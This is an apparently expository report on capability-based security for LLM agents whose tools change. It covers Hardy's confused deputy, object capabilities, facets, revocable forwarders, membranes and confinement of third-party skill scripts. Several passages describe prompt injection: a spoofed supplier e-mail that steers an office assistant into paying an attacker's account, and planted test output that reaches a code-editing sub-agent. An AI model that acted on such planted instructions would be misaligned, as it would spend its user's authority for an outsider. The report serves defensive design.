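# Capability-based access control for LLM agents whose tools change over time

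## Tools, authority and the problem capabilities were meant to solve

Capability-based access control limits what a computer program can reach. A program holds capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each designate a resource, such as a file or a mailbox, and carry the right to use it. Without a capability for a file, the program cannot even ask for it. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace the idea to a 1966 paper on operating systems by Dennis and Van Horn. Later designers built operating systems and programming languages around it. Researchers now apply it to LLM agents, in which a large language model (LLM) decides which operations to carry out on a user's behalf. The operations available to an agent tend to change while people are using it, which makes it much harder to decide who may do what.

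Writers on AI mostly use "capability" for something a model is able to do, such as writing code or planning a trip. This report uses "ability" for that and reserves "capability" for its security meaning, an unforgeable reference.

### How an agent acts

On its own, a language model only produces text. It can suggest a list of steps, but the user has to carry them out, for example by opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the e-mail (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In an agent, software called the host carries out the steps instead. The host gives the model a description of each available tool. A tool is an operation that the host runs when the model requests it. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host runs the operation and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another request or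 a final answer.

The host, not the model, accesses the mailbox. It uses a password or access token that someone stored in it earlier, or the rights of the account it runs under. So the model chooses the action, the host has the right to perform it, and the person who asked for the work is separate from both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that this separation is why older access rules fit agents badly.

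Because the model can only propose tool calls, a developer can add an authorisation gate, which is ordinary code outside the model that checks each proposed call before it runs. Surapani and colleagues argue that instructions to the model cannot replace this gate. Training makes a model propose fewer forbidden actions, but compliance remains probabilistic, and nobody can verify it against every input an attacker might try.

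Connecting a model to each new service used to take custom programming. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agent software a common way to find and call tools on a server. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the specification's section on tools, describes two requests that the agent's software sends. A `tools/list` request returns each tool's name, description and expected arguments, and a `tools/call` request runs a tool. The list may change, and a server can send a notice when it does. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. A model's visible tools are those whose descriptions it has at a given moment, but visibility does not by itself authorise their use.

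The protocol is now widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions rather than look things up.

A skill is a folder of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a file of instructions, `SKILL.md`. Anthropic (2025) created the format and made it an open standard in December 2025. A skill made only of text gives the host no new operation, but it does change the requests the model sends to the host. Any script in the folder runs as code with some account's rights.

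The same model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions, the skill's instructions and the body of every e-mail as text. Nothing in that text reliably distinguishes the user's orders from sentences that merely look like them. Prompt injection exploits this with text, in material the agent reads, that steers the agent to act against its user's wishes.

### An office assistant and its access matrix

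Suppose an accounts clerk at a small firm uses an assistant. At first, the assistant is allowed to read a mailbox and write to an invoices folder, so that it can save a copy of each supplier's invoice when it arrives. Some months later, the firm installs a third-party invoice skill, whose script reads amounts and due dates from the saved files. The firm then connects a payments tool so that the assistant can also pay the invoices.

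Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, supplied the standard way of writing down such an arrangement, the access matrix. Each row stands for a "domain", a context in which a program runs and which has its own rights. Each column stands for an object that needs protecting, and each cell lists what that domain may do to that object. For the firm, once the skill and the payments tool are in place, the matrix could look like this:

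| | Mailbox | Invoices folder | Payments tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | read, send, delete | read, write | pay |
| Assistant | read | write | pay |
| Invoice skill's script | | read | |

The matrix had no third row or third column on the assistant's first day. Most cells in a real system's matrix are empty, so designers seldom store the whole thing. One option is to store each column with its object as an access control list (ACL), which lists the users or programs that may use that object. The ACL of the payments tool names the clerk and the assistant. The other option is to store each row with its program. The assistant's row is its capability list, with one entry each for the mailbox, the folder and the payments tool.

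The third row exists only if somebody has set up the skill's script to run as a separate program with separate rights, which is an optimistic assumption. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) observe in *Capability Myths Demolished* that ACL systems in practice track user accounts and lump together all the programs that run under one account. On such a system, the script has no row of its own. It runs as the assistant and may do anything the assistant may do, including make payments.

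Even an accurate matrix shows only part of what a program can cause. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A permission is a direct right to invoke a resource, as the system records it at one moment. Authority covers every effect a program can cause, directly or through other programs that act for it. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has authority to read it. The invoice script is in Bob's position. Its mailbox cell is empty, but it can read the mail if the assistant passes it the text of each incoming e-mail. The table lists the script's permissions, but working out its authority also requires knowing how the assistant behaves, which depends on a language model and on whatever that model has just read.

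The last of these terms, ambient authority, means the rights a program can use merely by naming a resource, because of the account or session it runs under. Miller and colleagues compare it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for any visitor deemed worthy. Miller and Shapiro illustrate it with two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two strings. The program has to open the files itself, and since the user might type any name, it needs the right to open every file that the user can open. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open. The program then needs access only to those two files, although on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with all the user's rights.

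An agent with stored credentials is much closer to `cp`. The model supplies strings, such as a folder path or an account number, and the host acts on them with whatever rights its login has.

### The confused deputy

The classic account of what goes wrong under ambient authority comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) calls the story nearly true. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its programmers had the compiler write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

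The billing records were in the same directory, under the name (SYSX)BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the firm's billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse file names outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to files there. A rule against only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler each time a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output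 was correct when the programmers wrote it but, in Hardy's account, became wrong on the day Tymshare added the licence.

He thought the cause was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence. It was supposed to use the licence to write statistics and the user's rights to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to apply. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its own authority for a party who lacks it.

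A narrower licence would have reduced the problem but not removed it. The compiler needed one file and got a whole directory, but even with a licence for (SYSX)STAT alone, a user could have named that statistics file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten it. Tymshare tried a better solution, a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and state whose authority it was using. This worked for the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

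Hardy's solution was to pass capabilities instead of names. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. The user could supply only a capability he already had, so nobody could direct the compiler to the billing file by typing its name. Model Context Protocol makes the same distinction in a note on identifiers that a tool gives the model to carry from one call to the next, such as a shopping basket number. Where callers log in, it warns, such an identifier is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's rights on every call.

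### The same mistake by e-mail

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to file the morning's invoices, and the mailbox contains an e-mail from a stranger posing as a regular supplier. In it, the stranger tells any automated assistant that the supplier's bank details have changed and that an overdue invoice must be paid into the new account today.

1. The clerk's request starts the assistant, as a user's command started the compiler. It lends the assistant enough authority to read mail and save files.
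2. The assistant also has a standing right that this task does not call for, the stored payment credential. This is its home files licence.
3. The model reads the e-mail and takes the account number from it. The number plays the part of (SYSX)BILL: it is a bare name, and the person who supplied it has no right to the firm's money.
4. The model proposes a payment to that account, and the host attaches the credential.
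5. The payment service checks who is calling. The assistant is on its ACL, as the compiler's licence was in order at Tymshare, and the money goes out.

Every check in this sequence works as designed, but none of them establishes on whose behalf the assistant is paying. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an assistant with a read-only job passes the request to a finance sub-agent (a second agent working for the first) and the read-only limit does not carry over. *DelegateGuard* (2026) likewise treats this as the classic confused deputy problem, triggered by the content the agent was asked to read.

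*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy more narrowly. It writes R for the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, and finds a confused deputy where (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has access to the personnel database, although the employee does not. The test catches this real danger but would miss the stranger's e-mail, because the clerk is allowed to make payments and both pairs are therefore in R. To catch the e-mail, the test would have to check the permissions of the person whose words led to the payment, but the access matrix has no row for people who only send mail.

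The parallel with the compiler is close but not exact. Surapani and colleagues list three differences: the agent's decisions come from a model that depends on its prompt and is partly random, the authority is spread over several people and programs, and the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit command. The first difference seems the most serious. Hardy's compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging, so a programmer could give each its own capability. A model has no such separate parts for handling the clerk's purposes and the stranger's.

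Extra checks run into the problem Hardy described. The host could refuse account numbers that come from e-mails, but suppliers send their account numbers by e-mail. If it refused accounts that the firm has never paid, the first invoice from every new supplier would fail. Checks like these may still be worth having because they would stop some thefts, but they leave the payment credential available to any task the assistant is doing.

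With capabilities, the clerk's filing request would include references to the mailbox and the folder. The account number in the e-mail would be only a string of digits, because the assistant would have no capability to make a payment. Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy cannot arise under a strict form of this discipline. Miller and colleagues are more careful, and probably right to be. They claim that capabilities eliminate one common kind of confused deputy, in which an outsider names a resource he has no right to, and they add that a program holding several capabilities can still use one for the wrong purpose. If the clerk had asked the assistant to pay the morning's invoices, the assistant would have properly held a payment capability, and the stranger's account number might still have ended up in the call.

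On its first day, the assistant could have done little harm after reading the same e-mail. At worst, it would have saved a false invoice or copied some private mail into the folder. The e-mail became dangerous when the firm connected the payments tool, although nobody had changed the model, its instructions or the way it handled mail. Lampson gave rules for changing the cells of his matrix, but Miller and colleagues complain that most people remember and teach only the static table. An agent's table routinely gains and loses rows and columns, which raises the question of what should happen to authority when the tool set changes.

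## How a capability system works

An access matrix records who may do what at one moment. A capability system also has rules for how a program can obtain a right it lacked before, and these limit how the matrix can change. Those rules matter more than the matrix itself when an assistant keeps gaining tools.

### The capability list

Dennis and Van Horn published their design in 1966, when computers had begun to run many users' programs at once. In it, a supervisor, now called the kernel, controls all the other programs. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter on the first such systems, explains that the supervisor keeps a capability list, or C-list, for each running program. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory or a directory, and specifies what the program may do with it. For a block of memory, an entry might allow only reading, or reading and writing, or running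 the contents as code.

The program cannot edit its C-list directly. It refers to an object by the position of its entry in the list. When it tries to read from entry 3, the supervisor looks up entry 3 in that program's list, checks that the entry allows reading, and follows the pointer to the data. The number itself is not a capability. Any program can use the number 3, but it refers to the third entry in that program's own list. If that entry is empty, the supervisor suspends the program and notifies the one that started it.

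A program can start another one inside a new "sphere of protection", whose C-list is empty at first. The parent then copies in entries from its own list, with fewer access rights if it chooses, and can delete them later. It cannot pass on anything that is not in its own list. Most operating systems in use today instead start every program with all the rights of the user who launched it. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs a window, the player's input and perhaps one file for a saved game, but could also read the player's e-mail.

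The 1966 design contained a remedy for Hardy's compiler problem, 22 years before he published the story. A programmer could offer other users a "protected procedure", which ran with its own C-list when they called it. The caller passed it one capability along with the request. A compiler built this way could have kept the capability for the statistics file in its own C-list and received the one for the debugging file from the user, as Hardy later proposed.

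MIT built the first working version on a PDP-1, and students used it until the mid-1970s. It stored each program's C-list at the start of the program's own memory, where only the operating system could read or change it.

### Names with and without rights

The Unix commands `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` both copy a file, but `cp` receives two file names, while `cat` receives two open files. `cat` receives them as file descriptors, which are small numbers that index a table the kernel keeps for that process. It neither receives nor needs the file names, because each descriptor both identifies a file and carries the right to use it.

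Unix therefore already contains both styles, although Miller and Shapiro remark that people describe only the account permissions as its access control system. In their view, an object-capability system differs from Unix more by removing access through account permissions than by adding something to file descriptors. File descriptors are also not quite capabilities. Miller and colleagues point out that one process passes a descriptor to another through a Unix socket, and an ACL controls who may use that socket, so how far a descriptor can spread depends on ordinary file permissions.

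### Objects, references and messages

The object-capability model extends the C-list to every component of a program, however small. Miller and Shapiro define its parts as follows.

- An object is either a primitive or an instance. An instance combines code with state, and its state is a table of references to other objects.
- A reference designates one object and carries both the permission and the means to use it. A program cannot separate these.
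- A message is the only way for one object to affect another. An object can send messages only along references it holds, and it can include copies of its other references in them.
- The primitives are data, devices and a loader. Devices connect the system to the outside world. The loader creates a new instance from a piece of code and a table of references, and the instance starts with those references only.

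A capability is a reference to anything except data. Data, such as the number 7 or a stranger's bank account number, gives information but no access, and anyone who can work it out can have it. A capability system has no separate notion of partial access. A read-only mailbox is another object, which answers read requests and rejects all others.

An object can come to hold a reference in four ways:

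- Initial conditions: it held the reference when the system started.
- Parenthood: it created the other object, and so received the first reference to it.
- Endowment: its own creator held the reference and gave it a copy at birth.
- Introduction: an object that held references both to it and to the other object sent it a copy in a message.

It follows from this list that two groups of objects with no references between them, in either direction, can never become connected. This is the model's most important property, which Miller and Shapiro put as "only connectivity begets connectivity". A new object is connected only to its creator and to objects its creator already had references to, so it joins the creator's group. An introduction requires one object with references to both of the others, so all three must already be in the same group. Dropping a reference connects nothing. No single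 step can join the two groups, so no sequence of steps can.

Let H(*r*) be the set of objects that hold a reference to a resource *r*. Once *r* exists, H(*r*) can grow only when one of its members creates an object with a reference to *r* or sends that reference in a message. An object outside H(*r*) cannot add itself to H(*r*), whatever code it runs or messages it sends. This rule is attractive for agents because it doesn't require predicting what a language model will write.

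### The assistant's graph

In the office example, the clerk's software holds the first reference to everything. The arrows below point from each holder to the objects it can use.

```
Before the payments tool
  clerk's software -> mailbox, folder, assistant, script
  assistant        -> mailbox (read), folder (write), script
  script           -> folder (read)

The firm connects the payments tool
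  clerk's software -> mailbox, folder, assistant, script, PAYMENTS
  assistant        -> mailbox (read), folder (write), script
  script           -> folder (read)

The clerk introduces it to the assistant
  clerk's software -> mailbox, folder, assistant, script, PAYMENTS
  assistant        -> mailbox (read), folder (write), script, PAYMENTS
  script           -> folder (read)
```

The graph contains some history that the matrix leaves out. The assistant can write to the folder but not read it, so it cannot have given the invoice skill's script the right to read it. The clerk's software must have created the script with that right and then introduced the script to the assistant.

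Connecting the payments tool does not change what the assistant can access. At that point H(payments) has one member, the clerk's software, and nothing the model writes after reading an e-mail can add the assistant to that set. The assistant could still tell the clerk that a bill is overdue, and the clerk might believe it and pay. A rule about references does not prevent the assistant from exercising authority through a person in this way.

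The introduction adds only one arrow, but the assistant now holds references to both the payments tool and the script, so it can give the script a reference to the payments tool. The script's payments cell in the matrix is still empty, but the assistant can now fill it, whereas before only the clerk's software could. Miller and Shapiro write that analyzing the arrangement alone can show whether a program might gain access only as a reliable "no" or a "maybe". For the script, the answer was already "maybe" before the introduction, because the clerk's software held references to both the script and the payments tool. A firmer answer depends on how the programs that could pass on the reference behave, and a language model now drives one of them.

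### Four models and seven properties

Miller and colleagues say much of the disagreement about capabilities arises because people use the word for different things. They compare four models. "ACLs as columns" stores each column of the matrix with its resource. "Capabilities as rows" stores each row with its program, but doesn't specify how rights move between programs. In "capabilities as keys", a capability is a key that its holder can copy for anyone. "Object capabilities" is the model of references and messages described above, which Miller and colleagues say fits all the major capability systems.

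"Capability Myths Demolished" tests the models for seven properties, the first of which is "No Designation Without Authority". "Authority" here means direct access, which Miller and Shapiro call permission.

| Property | ACLs as columns | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No designation without authority: naming a resource always conveys the right to use it | impossible | unspecified | no | yes |
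| Dynamic subject creation: programs can create new holders of rights | not in practice | in practice | yes | yes |
| Subject-aggregated management: each program manages its own rights | not in practice | in practice | yes | yes |
| No ambient authority: a program must select the right it is using | no | no | yes | yes |
| Composability: a resource can itself hold rights | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
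| Access-controlled delegation: passing a right requires access to the recipient | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| Dynamic resource creation: new resources can appear | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Some of these properties depend on others. "No designation without authority" implies "no ambient authority", because every request has to designate a resource, and if designating it also conveys the right to access it, the requester has necessarily selected which right to use. The reverse does not hold. A person with a labelled key ring selects a key each time, but can still point to doors he has no key for.

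Object capabilities differ from keys in their composability and access-controlled delegation. Miller and colleagues think the key analogy explains why many researchers believed that capabilities could not be revoked or kept from spreading. Both beliefs are true of freely copied keys, but object-capability systems have patterns for revoking capabilities and for stopping their spread.

### Why the same matrix can belong to different systems

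Miller and colleagues argue that an ACL system and a capability system can grant the same permissions now and still differ in which changes are possible, who can make them and how much effort they take. Textbook readers often conclude that ACLs and capability lists are equivalent because both store the same access matrix, a belief Miller and colleagues call the Equivalence Myth. The security researcher David Wagner acknowledged that he had once roughly believed it.

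Suppose the assistant needs a helper program to sort mail. In a typical ACL system, the helper must first have a name that can go on the mailbox's list, and usually only an administrator can create one. Then somebody with the right to edit the list has to add the helper. The assistant doesn't have that right, and giving it the right would let it add or remove anybody. In an object-capability system, the assistant creates the helper and gives it the reference that the assistant itself uses to read the mailbox. Both systems start with the same access matrix, but only the object-capability system lets the assistant make this change itself, in a single step.

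This argument shows that the systems differ, but not that capabilities are always better. Nobody at the firm approved the helper or saw it appear, whereas the owner of an ACL would have. The seven properties, drawn up by people who design capability systems, also omit a strength of ACLs, which list everyone with permission to use a resource. Miller and Shapiro discuss an earlier paper in which Karger and Herbert make this point on behalf of a security officer investigating an incident, and reply that such a list misses everyone who reaches the resource through another program. That is true, but an incomplete list can still be a useful starting point.

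Only the first row of the table describes a strict impossibility. An ACL is stored with the resource and refers to programs, so programs need a separate name for the resource, and that name cannot carry the access right. The lack of subject creation is an observation about practice. Lampson suggested that individual processes could have their own rows in the access matrix, but in 2003 Miller and colleagues knew of no ACL system that did this. They explain that ACLs must refer to subjects by name, and those names are hard to keep up to date when subjects constantly appear and disappear. Designers therefore settled on user accounts, which change slowly.

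### New subjects and new resources

Miller and colleagues consider both dynamic subject creation and dynamic resource creation necessary for least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its task requires. A changing tool set tests these two properties more directly than any others.

An agent creates subjects all the time. Each run of a skill's script could be a separate subject, as could each sub-agent and each tool the agent writes for itself. A host that runs them all under one login cannot give them different rights. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) find the same gap in coding agents. A single policy for the whole task cannot give different rights to the sub-agent that runs the tests and the one that edits the source code. An attacker who plants instructions in the test output then reaches a sub-agent that can change the code,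 even though running the tests does not require that right.

Resource creation is easier to overlook, because nearly every system lets users create and delete files. Miller and colleagues give "POSIX capabilities", a Unix mechanism that shares little with capabilities except the name, as an example of a mechanism without it. POSIX capabilities divide an administrator's power into a fixed set of flags. The flag `CAP_CHOWN`, for example, allows a program to change the owner of any file on the system. No flag covers one particular file, and nobody can add a flag for a new file.

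If an agent host gives the clerk only one switch for "files" and another for "payments", the clerk cannot set permissions for the new invoices and suppliers that arrive every week. The clerk has to let the assistant pay either everyone or nobody. Adding a switch for each new tool lets the clerk control which tools the assistant uses, but not which accounts a payments tool can pay.

### How a system stops forgery

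All of this depends on programs being unable to make up references. Designers have three main ways of preventing it on one computer.

The oldest method is the C-list, in which the kernel keeps the references in its own table and programs handle only positions in it. File descriptors work this way, and Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, turns them into something much closer to capabilities. A program that enters Capsicum's "capability mode" can no longer open files by their global path names. It can use the descriptors it holds, open files below a directory for which it holds a descriptor, and receive further descriptors from other programs. In the small kernel seL4, a program can reach any object the kernel manages only through a position in the program's own set of capabilities.

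A programming language can give the same protection inside a single process. In E, the language Miller and Shapiro use for their examples, the expression `script.read(folder)` passes the script the object that the variable `folder` refers to, not the variable's name. E has no operation that turns a number or a string into a reference. C++ doesn't give this protection because its programs can convert an integer into a pointer. Java doesn't either, because its objects can exchange references through shared mutable global variables, even if neither object was ever given a reference to the other.

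Hardened JavaScript closes such gaps in a more widely used language. It freezes the built-in objects that all code shares and runs untrusted code in compartments that cannot reach files or the network unless the surrounding program passes in a reference. This is a practical version of the model's loader, and it would suit a third-party skill's script well.

The third method puts the protection in the processor. CHERI is an extension to processor designs that replaces ordinary pointers, which are just memory addresses, with capabilities. Each capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it covers, and the permitted kinds of access. According to *FRESCO* (2026), it takes up 128 bits on a 64-bit machine, plus one extra bit called the validity tag. The hardware stores the tag separately so that ordinary instructions cannot tamper with it. If a program alters the capability improperly,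 the hardware clears the tag and the capability stops working.

*PoisonCap* (2026) describes how the processor checks a capability's tag, bounds and permissions before every memory access. The capability itself holds all the information, so the processor consults no central table, and programs can copy capabilities freely. A program can narrow a capability's bounds but never widen them again. *μFork* (2025) lists Arm's Morello development board, SCI's CHERIoT devices and Codasip's X730 processor core as existing capability hardware.

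A capability is unforgeable only against certain kinds of attacker. CHERI's specification excludes physical attacks, and Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, simulated such attacks on an emulator, a program that imitates a CHERI processor. She either flipped chosen bits in memory or made the processor skip a check, and all four kinds of attack she tried succeeded with one or two precisely placed faults. Her results show how few faults an attacker needs, but not how hard it would be to cause them in real hardware. Physical attacks pose little risk to an office assistant, because its attackers send e-mails and rarely have physical access to the machine, although Schreyer notes that some techniques cause such faults remotely through software.

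A more practical limit for agents is that these references can point only to regions of memory, in CHERI, or to objects the kernel manages. The firm's mailbox and bank account are on other companies' servers, which cannot check the kernel's table or CHERI's tag. References that cross a network need secrets or cryptographic signatures instead.

### An ordinary tool call

To pay an invoice, the model writes something like `{"name": "pay", "arguments": {"account": "40718825", "amount": 480}}`. Bouras and colleagues describe the general form as a tool name *t* with arguments **a**.

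The tool name and the account number are both data, so the clerk could write that line, and the stranger could put the same line in an e-mail. The name designates a tool and the number designates a recipient, but neither shows that anyone authorised the payment. The right to make the payment comes from the credential that the host attaches afterwards. The call therefore fails the test of "no designation without authority". It also relies on ambient authority, because the model never selects the credential.

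A capability system can refer to tools by text names. Dennis and Van Horn's programs also used numbers that anyone could write, which was safe because the supervisor looked up each number in a list belonging to the program that asked. A host can treat tool names the same way if it keeps a separate list for each agent and refuses every call to a tool not on that agent's list. Leaving a tool out of the descriptions that the model sees is not enough, because the model might learn the name from an e-mail and the host might still run the call.

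Even a strictly enforced list of tools doesn't restrict the arguments an agent passes to them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) uses "capability gates" to mean controls on which tools an agent can see. It discusses an agent with a tool called `issue_refund`. If the host accepts any correctly formatted amount and destination, the paper argues, it has handed the authorisation decision to "an untrusted parser", namely the model. The list allows the agent to issue refunds, but nobody has decided whether a particular customer should get a particular refund.

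CapScope, a system by Bouras and colleagues, also checks the arguments of a call. It gives each agent a store of entries that the model cannot edit. Each entry has the form Cap[*e*, φ], where *e* is a kind of effect, such as writing a file, and φ is a test on the arguments, such as whether the path lies inside the folder `src`. A call with arguments **a** goes ahead if the agent's store has an entry for which the tool has the effect *e* and φ(**a**) is true. This is a strong authorisation check, but Bouras and colleagues call it "a host-side reference monitor rather than an object-capability system", since the model still names resources with strings.

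CapScope allows a call if any entry in the store covers it. This resembles trying every capability until one works, and Miller and colleagues warn that a program which does this can become a confused deputy even if it can tell its capabilities apart. For example, if an agent may write to one file for the user's task and to another for its own notes, a planted instruction can direct the user's text into the notes, and the check will pass. Giving each agent its own store reduces the problem because each store holds fewer entries.

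A host could go further and stop accepting account numbers. It would keep a table of payees for the task, and the model would write "pay payee 3". The number 3 would have meaning only in that table, as in a C-list, and the stranger's account would have no entry. The model could still choose the wrong payee from the table. And when a new supplier sends its first invoice, somebody has to decide whether the firm should be able to pay that account before adding it to the table.

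## Narrowing, withdrawing and confining authority

A capability has no setting for partial or temporary access, so a clerk who wants to let the assistant use half a mailbox, or a payments tool until Friday, has to hand over an object that allows only that use. Miller and Shapiro describe several such objects, most only a few lines long, and programmers knew the basic ones by the mid-1970s.

### Narrowing with a facet

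A facet is an object that offers part of what another object can do. The assistant's read-only mailbox is one:

```
read_only(mailbox):
    return a new object that answers
        list()    with mailbox.list()
        read(id)  with the text of mailbox.read(id)
```

The new object keeps the full mailbox reference in its private state. The assistant can send the object messages but cannot read that state, and the object does not support `send` or `delete`. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one in this way is called attenuation. In an agent, the facet has to run in the host, where the model can only write requests to it.

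The facet must return only the text of a message, a restriction that is easy to overlook. If `mailbox.read(id)` returned a message object with its own `delete` operation, the assistant could delete any message it read, which the facet was meant to prevent. The developers of KeyKOS met this problem. KeyKOS was a commercial operating system that Tymshare, the company in Hardy's story, began building in 1975, and its capabilities were called keys. According to *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986), a program with a "fetch key" could read the keys stored in a node, a block of sixteen slots, but could not replace them. However, one of those keys might give full access to a lower node, which the program could then change. The developers therefore added a "sense key", which weakens every key that a program reads through it.

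A facet can also fix an argument. For a supplier the firm already knows, the clerk's software could make this:

```
pay_supplier(payments, account, limit):
    return a new object that answers
        pay(amount)  by refusing if amount > limit,
                     otherwise with payments.pay(account, amount)
```

The assistant supplies only the amount, so it cannot enter the account number from the stranger's e-mail. It could still pay the right supplier the wrong amount, or pay twice.

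Facets also keep new rules out of the kernel. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, points out that where only the underlying platform can enforce policy, each new rule adds code that everybody has to trust. A bug in the `pay_supplier` facet could expose the payments tool but not the mailbox, because the facet holds no reference to the mailbox.

### A forwarder with an off switch

Withdrawing access takes two objects that share a variable. David Redell described the pattern, now usually called the caretaker, in 1974:

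```
revocable(target):
    forwarder = a new object that, on any message,
                    passes it to target and returns the reply,
                    or refuses if target is empty
    revoker   = a new object that, on revoke(), empties target
    return forwarder, revoker
```

Suppose the clerk wants the assistant to pay the month's bills and then lose access to the payments tool.

1. The clerk's software makes the pair, keeps the revoker and sends the assistant the forwarder.
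2. The assistant sends a copy of the forwarder to the invoice skill's script, which it can do because it holds a reference to the script.
3. The script asks the forwarder to pay a bill, and the payment goes through. The clerk may have no idea that the script can do this.
4. The clerk's software calls `revoke()`, which empties `target`.
5. The next payment request fails, whether it comes from the assistant or the script.

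Revocation also cuts off the script because the assistant never had the payments tool itself and could pass on only what it had. Only the forwarder gained a reference to the payments tool, and its code never gives that reference away. Even if the forwarder spread to twenty programs, one call would stop them all, including any that the clerk wanted to keep. A clerk who lends a tool to two programs should therefore make a forwarder for each. If the assistant wraps its forwarder in a second one before sending it to the script, it too can cut off the script and keep its own access.

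Many researchers have nonetheless believed that nobody can revoke access in a capability system. Miller and colleagues call this the Irrevocability Myth and quote a 2001 paper in which Chander, Dean and Mitchell call revocation "infeasible" where capabilities are unforgeable references. The belief is partly true, because after step 5 the assistant and the script still hold the forwarder and nobody can take it from them. However, they have lost the authority to pay. Nothing appears to have changed if one looks only at permissions, since the assistant never had permission to use the payments tool and still has permission to use the forwarder. Miller and Shapiro say that, as far as they know, nobody who called revocation impossible had found a flaw in Redell's reasoning.

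Forwarders make audits harder, because a list of who holds the payments tool would now show only the clerk's software and a forwarder. Rajunas and colleagues planned a database that would record every KeyKOS connection and its history, but in 1986 they had only a prototype.

A forwarder also adds a step to every request. In KeyKOS, a call from one program to another took about 200 machine instructions. Miller and colleagues report that KeyKOS and its successor EROS cached the destination of a chain of forwarders so that most requests could skip the chain. An agent already waits for a language model before each tool call, so the extra step would add little to the total delay.

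### The membrane

The caretaker works only if the resource behind it doesn't hand out direct references. Suppose the payments tool returns a receipt object for each payment, and the receipt has an operation that repeats the payment. The forwarder passes the receipt to the assistant as a direct reference, so the assistant can still use it to pay the same bill again after the clerk calls `revoke()`. Rajunas and colleagues warned that if two sides can exchange keys, nobody can be sure of severing the connection, although they thought an extra object monitoring the exchange would sometimes be enough.

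A membrane is a forwarder that does this monitoring. It wraps every reference that crosses it, in either direction:

```
membrane(target):
    on = true
    wrap(x):
        if x is data, return x
        return a new object that, on any message m(args),
            refuses if on is false,
            otherwise returns wrap( x.m( wrap(each arg) ) )
    switch = a new object that, on revoke(), sets on = false
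    return wrap(target), switch
```

The receipt now comes back in its own wrapper, as does anything the assistant later obtains from the receipt. All the wrappers check the same variable `on`, so one call to the switch disables them all. Miller gives a version of this code and says it is secure but too inefficient for practical use. For example, it adds another wrapper to a reference each time the reference crosses.

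Membranes suit a tool set that changes. The clerk's software can install the invoice skill's script behind a membrane, so that the script receives the folder, and every file object the folder returns, in wrappers. If the script gives the assistant a helper object, that object is wrapped too. To remove the skill, the clerk switches off the membrane, without having to list what the script was given or what it gave to others.

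*Capability Myths Demolished* and *Paradigm Regained* use short examples to argue for such patterns. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017) gives machine-checked specifications for several of them, including the caretaker and the membrane, when they interact with untrusted code. Such proofs apply to a formal model of a language, so someone still has to write the real membrane correctly and make sure that the script didn't start with a reference that hadn't passed through it.

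### Confining a program somebody else wrote

The invoice skill comes from a third party. The clerk has to let its script read the firm's invoices, but the script might send them to its author. In 1973, Butler Lampson gave the name "confinement problem" to the problem of running someone else's program on private data without letting it leak the data.

Miller and Shapiro compare confining a program to buying a pocket calculator in the days before wireless. The buyer couldn't be sure the sums were right, but could see that the calculator had no wires coming out of it and so couldn't send the figures to its manufacturer. A program's references correspond to the wires, because a confined program can send data out only through the references it holds.

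The comparison depends on the loader, which starts a new program from some code and a table of references. Miller calls the necessary guarantee "loader isolation", which means that the program starts with only the references in the table, and that the loader gives the only reference to the new program to whoever asked for it to be loaded. A loader breaks this guarantee if it accepts "magic names", which are names in the code that it connects to something powerful that nobody put in the table. Java does this with some of its system classes, and Unix does it with many of its system calls. An ordinary Python script can also open files and network connections whatever its caller passes to it. A host that simply runs the skill's script in Python therefore does not confine it, even if the host passes it only a read-only folder.

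With a sound loader, the skill's author can supply the code and the clerk's software can supply the references:

```
make_factory(code):
    return a new object, stamped GENUINE, that answers
        new(references)  with load(code, references)

install(factory):
    refuse unless factory carries the GENUINE stamp
    return factory.new({ invoices: read_only(folder) })
```

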